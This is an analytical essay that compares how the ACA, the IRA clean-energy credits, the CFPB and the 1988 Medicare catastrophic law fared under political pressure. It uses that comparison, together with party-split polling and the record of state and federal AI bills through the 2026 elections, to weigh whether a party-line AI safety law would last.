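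In a KFF survey, 9 per cent of 2025 customers said they were uninsured in 2026. Fictitious customers do not answer surveys, so this result can be used to estimate roughly how many real people lost insurance. If between 16.5 million and 22 million of the customers were real, about 1.5 to 2 million people did. Some of them would have lost coverage in an ordinary year. Fraud controls probably explain part of the drop in enrolment, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

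### How much of the law still works

About 10 million people a year had marketplace coverage before the pandemic, according to Nelson and colleagues. In February 2026, 19.2 million people had it, more than in any year before 2024. Without the 2.6 million enrolments that the government still considers suspect, the total would be 16.6 million, about two-thirds more than before the pandemic. The projected average for 2026, 17.5 million, is also well above the pre-pandemic level.

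This is a little surprising, because the federal subsidy schedule is now roughly the one Congress wrote in 2010. Some people moved to the marketplaces after losing Medicaid or leaving plans sold outside the marketplaces, and may have had few other options. State subsidies and silver loading also helped.

The marketplaces may shrink further. In early reports for 2027, sign-ups were 12 to 17 per cent lower than a year before in California, Colorado, Maine and Maryland, but unchanged in New Mexico, according to Gaba (2026), in *Shorter Trump HHS*. Part of the drop may be due to timing. Colorado, for example, changed its automatic renewals, so more customers have to choose a plan themselves. More insurers are also leaving the marketplaces than entering them, according to KFF's *Affordable Care Act*.

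The marketplaces still function, judging by the number of people they cover. But many customers have less protection than in 2025 because their deductibles are higher, and people with incomes just above the cut-off for subsidies may be unable to afford insurance.

The Medicaid expansion faces its hardest test from January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the 2025 law will leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. That is more than a fifth of the 45 million who had coverage through the ACA in 2025, though some of the losses would come from older parts of Medicaid. If the estimate is right, Republicans will have caused nearly half of the 22 million increase forecast for the Senate's 2017 replacement bill without repealing the ACA.

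## How other laws have fared

More than half of the federal agencies set up after 1946 were gone by 1997, and changes of party control were among the main causes. Survivorship bias makes such endings easy to overlook, because people remember a law that survived seven years of repeal attempts better than one that quietly ended. Eric Patashnik made a similar point in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, saying that people believe government programmes are immortal because they think of Social Security and the interstate highways and overlook the programmes that died.

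Health coverage may be an exception. Scheffler cites Ezekiel Emanuel's survey of eleven countries' health systems, which found that only Australia had ever undone universal coverage, and only for about two years. But the ACA never covered everyone, and Scheffler thinks new American programmes are much easier to remove than older ones.

### How often Congress undoes its laws

In a 2010 article, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Patashnik and Zelizer report that a spending programme had about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly fell. In the interview, Patashnik put the yearly chance of a programme ending or changing form at 4 to 5 per cent. At those rates, about 10 per cent of programmes end within a decade, and about 34 to 40 per cent end or change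 form.

Programmes were more likely to end when the parties' strength in Congress had shifted since their creation, which supports the usual fear about party-line laws. But 1 per cent a year is a poor guide to the risk for the ACA, because many programmes in the study were small and had no organised opponents, whereas one of the two main parties had promised to repeal the ACA.

Jordan Ragusa, another political scientist, studied larger laws, using David Mayhew's list of landmark legislation from 1951 to 2006 and a legal database that records later repeals. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), published five months after the ACA passed, applies his results to that law. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then declined. Divided government in later years lowered the risk by an estimated 25 per cent. The risk was 20 per cent lower if the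 party that had passed the law still controlled at least one chamber.

Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress repealed even one of its provisions. Under the model, the ACA had a 52 per cent chance of this in 2011 and 2012 if Republicans won only the House, which they did. In April 2011 Congress removed a rule that would have made businesses file a tax form for every supplier they paid more than $600. Obama signed the repeal, since Democrats disliked the rule too. By Ragusa's measure, Congress had repealed the ACA within 13 months. The measure helps show how often Congress reopens a law, but the loss of a paperwork rule counts the same as the loss of the Medicaid expansion.

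The ten-year peak was a better forecast, because Congress repealed the Cadillac tax and the taxes on insurers and device makers in December 2019, almost ten years after the ACA passed.

In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) counted only major repeals, which they identified from old newspapers and reference books. They found 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. To estimate what made a repeal more likely, they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

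The risk of repeal was highest when the majority party was ideologically united and had just regained power after a long time in the minority. Each condition also increased the effect of the other. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a summary of the research, Ragusa and Birkhead give the example of 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after decades of mostly Democratic control. One standard deviation more unity among Republicans would have raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 per cent. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

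By this measure, Republicans were less of a threat to existing laws in 2017 than in 1995. Counting the House and Senate separately over the previous five Congresses, they had been in the minority nine times out of ten before 1995, but only six times out of ten before 2017. In 2017 they were also divided over what should replace the ACA. The model therefore fits the failure of repeal reasonably well, although six out of ten is still a long time in the minority.

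Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amends significant laws, whether to strengthen or weaken them. Laws lasted longer in their original form if a strong, unified coalition had passed them. Congress was more likely to amend a law if government had been divided, or the House and Senate had disagreed, when it passed. According to a report on the grants database Grantome, their follow-up project again found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government.

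### Does a party-line vote make repeal likelier?

Maltzman and Shipan's results point in opposite directions for a party-line law. Such a law usually passes when one party controls the whole government, which they associate with durability, but it also passes over heavy opposition, which they associate with later amendment.

Ragusa found that, over a long enough period, laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, though Maltzman and Shipan found that they were amended sooner. Both can be true, because many amendments improve or enlarge a law. Congress strengthened the ACA by amending it in 2021, for example.

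None of these findings directly compares party-line laws with bipartisan laws. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are few party-line laws to study. For *Nonparty Government*, James Curry and Frances Lee identified the priorities of each majority party in Congress from 1985 to 2016. According to the University of Maryland, majorities clearly achieved only ten of the 254 priorities without support from the minority party's members and top leaders.

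Some prominent party-line laws have lasted. No Republican voted for the 1993 budget law, which raised taxes on high earners. Bill Clinton's veto protected the new top rate through six years of Republican Congresses, and it lasted until George W. Bush signed a tax cut in 2001. The 2017 tax law passed without a Democratic vote, but Democrats left most of it in place when they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022.

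Those two laws mainly changed taxes, so Congress could pass them through reconciliation. Most regulation cannot pass that way, and neither party has often had sixty senators. There are therefore very few past examples of regulatory laws passed by one party, as a party-line AI safety law would be.

Support from both parties does not guarantee that a law will last, either. Mayhew and Yan identify three great repeal drives since 1900, partly from newspaper counts in Ragusa and Birkhead's later book *Congress in Reverse* (2020). Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded, and party seems to have played no role when Congress approved Prohibition. The drive against part of the Taft–Hartley labour law failed, although Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of the law nine times between 1948 and 1980.

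### Clean-energy money in Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 is closely comparable to the ACA because it passed without a Republican vote and created beneficiaries in places that Republicans represent. It extended the enhanced health credits and gave companies tax credits for producing clean electricity and manufacturing products such as batteries and solar panels. Households could get credits for electric cars and home improvements.

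Official estimates in 2022 put the cost of the energy credits at about $270 billion over ten years. Most of the credits had no overall spending limit, and the estimates rose as it became clear how many companies would claim them.

The law's incentives have largely benefited Republican districts, according to a Politico article reposted in Climate Power's *ICYMI*. Some of those districts' representatives defended the credits. In 2024, 18 House Republicans publicly opposed repealing them, and 21 signed a letter in March 2025, Utility Dive reported. The Republican majority was so small that these members could have defeated any bill the Democrats also opposed. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who organised the letter, warned, "Don't just think you can repeal these things and have our support."

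In May 2025 the House passed its version of that year's budget bill by 215–214. Under that version, companies would have only 60 days after the law took effect to begin construction if they wanted to claim several of the credits. Two weeks later, a group of House Republicans led by Jen Kiggans of Virginia asked the Senate for gentler terms. They wrote that companies had cancelled or delayed more than $14 billion in energy projects since January (House Republicans, 2025). The published letter has 12 signatures, though Brugger (2025), in *13 House Republicans urge Senate to save green credits*, counted 13.

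The House approved the final bill 218–214 on July 3. Of the 12 signers, only Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania voted no. The bill would have failed if two more had joined him. In the Senate, Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Jerry Moran and Thom Tillis had warned against repealing the credits. Of the four, only Tillis voted no, and Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

*These Republicans Promised to Protect Clean Energy* (Nelson, 2025), a memo for the campaign group Evergreen Action, compares such members' promises with their votes. Mark Amodei of Nevada, for example, had called keeping the manufacturing and clean-vehicle credits a "red line", but voted for the bill both times.

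The final law ended the electric-car credits in September 2025. Wind and solar projects could still qualify if they began construction by July 4, 2026, or started operating by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power and energy storage lasted longer. The cuts were expected to save roughly $500 billion over ten years, nearly twice what the credits were originally expected to cost. Because the credits had become more popular with companies, cutting them freed up more money to pay for tax cuts.

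Nelson's claim that the Senate did not fix the House bill is too harsh. The Senate gave wind and solar developers a year to begin construction instead of 60 days, and let companies keep the right to sell their credits, which the June letter had requested. The letter did not ask the Senate to keep the credits intact, though some of its signers had earlier asked the chair of the House tax committee to preserve them. In May, Kiggans and Garbarino had introduced a bill to phase out some of the credits, according to a statement from Kiggans' office, *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform*.

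Three Republican senators had held out for the ACA in 2017, when defeating a repeal bill left the law as it was. One reason these Republicans gave way is that the 2025 bill also extended the expiring tax cuts of 2017, so its defeat would have raised most households' taxes in January 2026 unless Congress passed something else. Loss aversion, which usually protects existing benefits, was now a reason to vote for the bill.

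The credits' beneficiaries were also less visible than the ACA's. Much of what they stood to lose was future investment, and people do not miss an unbuilt factory the way they miss health insurance. The Politico article also noted that keeping the credits would make it harder to cut spending without touching Medicaid. The Republicans who wanted to protect both were defending programmes that competed for the same money.

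### A consumer regulator without its staff

An AI safety law would probably have more in common with Dodd–Frank, the 2010 banking law passed after the financial crisis. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for its final version. The law created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its benefits are widely spread and hard to notice, since few people know when it has spared them an illegal fee.

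Dodd–Frank left much of the detail to regulators, which gave banks and other firms many more chances to weaken it. Patashnik and Zelizer write that 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law in the first three months of 2011. Regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed by September 2013. Republicans in Congress also refused to increase several agencies' budgets by much, a way of weakening enforcement that the public rarely notices.

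The sponsors tried to protect the consumer bureau from such pressure by funding it through the Federal Reserve, the central bank, instead of Congress's annual spending bills. They also gave it a single director to help it act independently. Senate Republicans blocked Elizabeth Warren, who had first proposed the bureau, from becoming its director.

The bureau came through Trump's first term fairly well. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have removed many of its powers, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did cancel a bureau rule that would have helped customers sue banks as a group, using a procedure that lets a simple majority overturn a recent regulation. Vice President Mike Pence broke a tie in the Senate. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting director, asked the Federal Reserve for no new money for one quarter and spent the bureau's reserves instead. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled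 that the president could dismiss the director at will, and in 2024 it upheld the bureau's funding 7–2.

Trump has done much more damage in his second term. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the new acting director, told staff to stop nearly all their work. That April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the roughly 1,700 employees. The employees' union had already sued, and a federal judge blocked the dismissals while the case continued.

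Senate Republicans also wanted to use the 2025 budget law to eliminate the bureau's funding. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this would violate the Byrd rule. So Republicans instead cut the maximum the bureau could take from the Federal Reserve by almost half, from about $820 million a year to about $445 million.

In November 2025 the administration argued that the bureau could not legally draw any money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A judge rejected the argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. Lawsuits had kept the bureau open but could not make its leaders enforce the law vigorously. Congress could restore the higher limit only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

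The bureau still exists in law, but it functions far less than it once did. One reason is that a single federal agency did most of the work, so a hostile president could stop it by ordering the staff to stop. The ACA gives many of its tasks to states and private insurers, which presidents cannot direct as easily.

States have taken over some of the bureau's work. Early in 2025 the bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest, and New York's attorney general then filed a similar one. But state lawsuits are no substitute for routine federal inspections of large banks.

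Patashnik and Zelizer wrote in 2013 that Dodd–Frank would be safer if banks complied by making changes that would be costly to reverse. They reported that Wall Street seemed to prefer a weakened law to full repeal, because some government oversight gave banks political cover. They also warned that opponents could dismiss the law as a response to an old crisis if the stock market boomed. An AI safety law passed after an accident could face the same objection after a few years without another accident.

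### The law that both parties passed and repealed

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act passed with much broader support than the Affordable Care Act. In June 1988 the House approved the final version by 328–72 and the Senate by 86–11. But in October 1989 the House voted 360–66 to repeal it, and the repeal became law before the end of the year.

Ronald Reagan had agreed to the new benefits on the condition that older people paid for them. A higher monthly premium for Medicare's doctor coverage was to raise about a third of the money. Better-off beneficiaries were to pay the rest through an extra charge that rose with their income tax. Even the maximum charge was less than the insurance value of the new benefits, according to Patashnik and Zelizer.

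But many retirees already had similar coverage through a former employer or a private policy, so the new benefits were worth less to them than their official value. Better-off retirees were the most likely to have this coverage, and they also had to pay the most. In August 1989 elderly protesters in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax committee, and he had to leave on foot.

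The parts of the law that survived, including Medicaid's help with Medicare costs for poor beneficiaries, did not depend on the unpopular charge. When Congress again added drug coverage to Medicare in 2003, it paid for most of the benefit from general taxes, and the benefit has lasted. How Congress paid for the benefit appears to have mattered more than how many members of each party voted for it.

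### Comparing the four laws

| | ACA coverage | Clean-energy credits | Consumer bureau | 1988 Medicare law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support at passage | One party | One party | Almost entirely one party | Both parties |
| Who gains | Patients, hospitals, insurers and states | Energy companies, manufacturers and some households | Borrowers and savers, mostly without knowing it | Older people with very large medical bills |
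| How soon | Mostly after four years | At once for households, over years for factories | After about a year, case by case | Mostly after the charges began |
| Who pays | Taxpayers and parts of the health industry | Taxpayers | Financial firms, and the Federal Reserve for its budget | The beneficiaries |
| Who administers it | States, insurers and federal agencies | Federal tax authorities | One federal agency | Federal agencies |
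| What removal looks like | Patients lose insurance | Companies build fewer projects | Fewer inspections and lawsuits | Many older people pay less |
| Result | Core remains, with cuts in 2025 | Large parts ended from 2025 | Law remains, but enforcement is much weaker | Mostly repealed in 1989 |

Whether a law survives is most closely related to what voters would notice if it were removed. Repealing the ACA in 2017 would have taken insurance from millions of people, whereas repealing the 1988 law reduced many voters' bills. The clean-energy credits and the consumer bureau fall between the two. Both helped people, but few of those people would have received a letter telling them what they had lost.

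A clear source of funding other than the beneficiaries also seems to help a law survive, though it did not save the energy credits. Early benefits show no relation to survival in these four cases. The energy credits began sooner than the ACA's main benefits and were cut back more. This does not show that delay is harmless, because Obama's veto protected the ACA while few people had yet benefited from it.

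How long a law has before its opponents take full control may matter more than any of the traits in the table. Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers almost seven years after the ACA passed, but less than two and a half years after the Inflation Reduction Act did. Many hospitals had reorganised around the ACA by 2017, while many energy projects were still only plans in 2025.

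Organised beneficiaries may also matter more than visible ones. Galvin and Thurston (2020), in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, point to the tax deduction for gifts to charity, which has existed since 1917. Most voters give it little thought, but charities defend it. Galvin and Thurston cite research that similarly attributes the ACA's resilience to hospitals and insurers. But energy companies were organised too, and they lost much of their funding in 2025.

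Four cases cannot settle which of these explanations is right. The laws differ in so many ways that several explanations fit all four results, and I did not choose the cases at random. Three of the cases are also not independent, because one budget law, which passed the Senate on a tie-breaking vote, cut Medicaid, the clean-energy credits and the bureau's funding in July 2025.

That shared vote also suggests another explanation: the Republican Party had changed more than the laws had. The ACA and the consumer bureau both got through 2017 with their main statutory powers and funding intact, and both suffered large cuts in 2025. By then both were eight years older and the ACA had many more customers, so theories that laws grow safer with age would have predicted the opposite. But by 2025 the party was more willing to follow its leaders, even when its own members had warned in writing about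 what the bill would do to their districts.

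## Party votes, polls and the fate of AI rules so far

In 2025 almost all the House Republicans who had pleaded for the clean-energy credits eventually voted to cut them. An AI safety law could run into the same party discipline, so its prospects depend on what Republican leaders want as well as what Republican voters want. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that most Republican voters want more regulation, but Donald Trump has argued against slowing AI down because he fears losing ground to China.

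### What voters in each party want

In February and March 2026, pollsters asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties chose "too little", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, but the share was 24 points higher among Democrats. Among Republicans, 39 per cent chose "about the right amount" and only 7 per cent chose "too much", according to the center's full results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

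Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 people on a similar question in October, for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). Four more polls split their results by party:

- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a polling project aligned with the Democrats
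- a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*
- a May 2026 poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*
- *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 2026

| Source | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
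| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Miami Herald | Support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| *Trump and AI* | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80 | 73 | 7 |
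| Fox News | Put protecting the public interest first | 83 | 77 | 6 |

The gap between the parties is narrowest on questions about priorities and widest on questions about the government's performance. A Republican who says the government has done too little is criticising their own party's administration. In *Trump and AI*, the parties differed by only 7 points on safety, but 40 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Another 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure.

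All these gaps are much smaller than the one on the ACA, which was 58 points in both October 2010 and September 2025. But the comparison makes AI look less divisive than it might prove to be, because KFF asked about a particular law that people associated with a particular president, while the AI polls mostly ask about general ideas. No one has yet had to defend or attack a federal AI safety law associated with a particular politician.

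One question in the Annenberg survey did name politicians, asking whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center presents this 65-point gap, the smallest of the eight, as a sign that AI is less polarised than other issues, though it was only one point smaller than the gap on prescription drug prices. The share of people who answered "about the same" was higher on AI than on any other issue, at 24 per cent, and this is better evidence that opinions have not settled.

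Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trusted with AI, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead on AI by 42 per cent to 29. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September, had Democrats ahead too. Opinion probably did not move that far in two weeks. Voters with weak views about the parties on an issue tend to give different answers to slightly different questions.

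AI has also become more important to voters. Navigator Research found that the share of people who put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but well behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61 per cent. A Republican who votes against an AI safety law may therefore lose few supporters, even if many are disappointed.

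### Companies and China

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in their views of AI companies. The Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of 100 well-known companies. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher, according to The Washington Times (2026). The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of 1 point. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products earlier that year, so people may be judging the companies partly by their relations with the president.

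The newspaper's statement that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies goes too far. In the same poll, 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44 per cent of Republicans. But most Republicans told Agsten and Bruine de Bruin that they did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when building data centres.

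Competition with China divides the parties more sharply. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important to be the world leader in AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries to reduce that danger, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead.

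Respondents to the Fox News poll split similarly on working with other countries on AI regulation, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring that the United States act alone. Yet large majorities of both parties supported international treaties to regulate large-scale AI in *Common Ground 2026* (2026), by Voice of the People (VOP). VOP usually gives respondents a briefing and arguments from both sides before they answer, which may account for the difference. In a campaign, voters would hear the arguments from politicians they already support or dislike.

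A law that only required developers to test their models and report the results might avoid the China question. More Republicans would oppose a law that slowed or stopped development, because it would raise that question.

### What divided state legislators

State legislatures have voted on far more AI laws than Congress has. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied these legislatures in *How New Issues Become Polarized* to learn how a new issue comes to divide the parties. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also traced the debates behind four sets of AI rules that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

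They identify four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or debate that can set the parties against each other: how sponsors define the problem, what the law would make people do, who argues for and against it, and which existing policy area it seems to belong to.

The way a bill defines the problem can matter a great deal to whether both parties support it. In 2019 a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed rules for software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued about whether racial bias existed at all. The sponsor then dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The legislature passed this version unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews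 passed with support from both parties. When a 2021 amendment added a requirement that some employers report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted against it.

Legislators in the survey also disagreed about which policy tools to use. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted something looser. They were also about 31 points less willing to increase the government's own expertise in AI. Support for making companies carry out risk assessments did not differ significantly by party, but it was only 45 per cent overall.

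Two Colorado bills suggest that the witnesses and the policy area also affect how parties vote. In 2021, a bill against discrimination by insurers' pricing software passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were on one side, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups were on the other. No academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed it. This bill was stricter, but some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped that the bill covered schools as well as policing, because the parties already had fixed positions on policing.

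The survey is weak evidence of agreement. Only about 2 per cent of those invited took part, and only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so a real difference between the parties could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The four cases are all laws that passed, so they leave out any bill that failed because of party conflict. The study also ends in 2022, before most legislators had used a chatbot. Jacobson and colleagues think easy cooperation has been ending as AI companies have learned to lobby and proposals have become stricter.

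By these triggers, an AI safety law has one advantage, which is that the danger of developers losing control of a powerful model is new and neither party inherited a position on it. The other triggers are less favourable. A law with any force would need formal rules and government experts, and its hearings would probably set companies against campaigners, as the insurance bill's did.

### What has happened to AI rules under pressure

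Few AI rules are old enough to have been tested, but their record already differs from the ACA's.

| Rule | Who made it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order on AI safety, October 2023 | President Joe Biden alone | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Democratic legislature and governor | In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 |
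| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Democratic legislature | The Democratic governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Democratic legislature and governor | It took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Both parties in the legislature, Democratic governor | The governor signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to soften it, with a start date of January 2027 |
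| European Union's AI Act, 2024 | Large cross-party majority in the European Parliament | In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months |

Biden's order, which lasted less than fifteen months, required companies training the largest models to tell the federal government the results of their safety tests. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, so its end is weak evidence of how a statute would fare. The government's AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden to test models, outlasted the order as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Jacobson and colleagues note.

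Elsewhere, the party that had made the rules did most of the damage, usually under pressure from industry and before the rules took effect. Colorado's law was meant to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and then pressed for changes. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers take precautions against catastrophes. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the veto followed intense pressure from the industry and from prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Newsom later signed the milder SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

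The AI Act shows that broad support does not prevent this either. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, but within two years the Commission, which had written the first draft, proposed delaying much of it. The proposed delay left the Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models largely unchanged.

The delay of Colorado's AI law is close to the slow failure that theories of diffuse benefits predict for regulation, since it took no benefit away from anyone in the state.

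The most direct attempt to block state AI laws failed. In May 2025 the House passed its budget bill by one vote, with a clause barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then tied the clause to $500 million in new broadband grants so that it would count as a budget matter under the Byrd rule. The Senate's parliamentarian surprised many people by accepting this change. A state that took any of the new money and kept its AI laws would also have risked its share of an older $42.5 billion fund. That share equalled 22 per cent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 per cent of New York's, so the pressure would have been greatest on rural, mostly Republican states.

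Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general objected. Obsolete describes two groups of Republican opponents in Congress: those, such as Josh Hawley, who distrusted big technology companies, and those who wanted to protect states' powers. A late change cut the ban to five years to win the support of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she later withdrew it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

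The vote overstates the support for AI regulation. The clause was already certain to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many of the other senators who did so were defending laws on child safety or faked images, or the right of states to decide for themselves. The vote does show that Republican senators would oppose the industry and the White House when their own governors asked them to.

The episode also shows that the Byrd rule would protect an AI safety law less than it seemed to. Cruz nearly found a way for a bare majority to block state laws by attaching conditions to a grant. A future majority could try the same method, and the sponsors of a safety law could conceivably use it too.

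Trump kept opposing state AI laws after the vote, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. According to a lawyer quoted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), the Trump administration also helped kill AI bills in Republican-run Utah and Florida. Several other Republican states have passed AI laws in the last two years, though those in Democratic states go further. The main division over AI has therefore been partly within the Republican Party, between Trump's White House and some Republican states.

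### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is an attempt at a deal between the parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. They took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier AI developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would also override some state laws.

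Obernolte had been a leading supporter of the ten-year ban on state rules. But months before the Senate vote, he had also said that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing". The bill fits that view, since companies would get one set of national rules and safety advocates would get federal duties on developers. Whether this is good for safety depends on how strict the federal rules are compared with the state laws they replace.

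The bill had not become law by the midterm elections. Unless it does before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

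Their bill is more likely than the other to divide the parties, because it combines a new government department with a halt that would raise the question of China. Democrats are not yet united behind it. Scott Peters, a moderate Democrat from California, called the debate so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact", Bracy reports.

### After the 2026 election

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. AI did not seem to have decided many votes, except in local contests over data centres, where voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict them.

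Those seats would be enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to get it past a filibuster or a veto:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed with 56 Democratic senators and 261 House Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |

Democrats could avoid needing the votes of four Republican senators by abolishing the filibuster, but Trump could still veto the bill. An AI safety law that every Republican opposes therefore has to wait for another president, who cannot take office before January 2029. Democrats would then also need to hold both chambers, and either have sixty senators, as they briefly did for the ACA, or change the Senate's rules.

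Hashim expects a law much sooner. He predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks that the scale of the defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump might sign such a bill after blaming his advisers for the loss. The forecast about Congress is plausible, since four senators is not many and at least that many Republicans have already quarrelled with the technology industry. The forecast about Trump is more of a guess, since he had resisted a slowdown despite public disapproval. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in October.

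A law that Trump signed would differ from the ACA because some Republican senators would have voted for it, and Republicans could not easily campaign against it as something Democrats had forced on them. But the evidence is mixed on whether laws passed under divided government last longer, and Congress repealed the 1988 Medicare law even though Ronald Reagan had signed it.

### The argument among safety advocates

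People who campaign for AI safety disagree about how much to fear becoming one party's cause. The most worried often point to climate change. Environmentalists presented it as a danger to everyone, but the remedies threatened particular industries, which spent decades portraying the issue as left-wing. The remedies also resembled what the left already wanted, such as regulation and international agreements. Many AI safety proposals likewise threaten particular industries and resemble what the left already wants. On this view, advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties for every bill and keep quiet about unrelated causes, since each one gives some people a reason to distrust them.

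They also cite Biden's order, for which advocates took their proposals to a friendly administration instead of waiting for Congress. Some of those advocates now believe this made many Republicans hostile to ideas they had previously had no opinion on. Others reply that the hostility was mostly towards Biden and has proved shallow. The Senate's 99–1 vote and the Republican states' own AI laws give this view some support.

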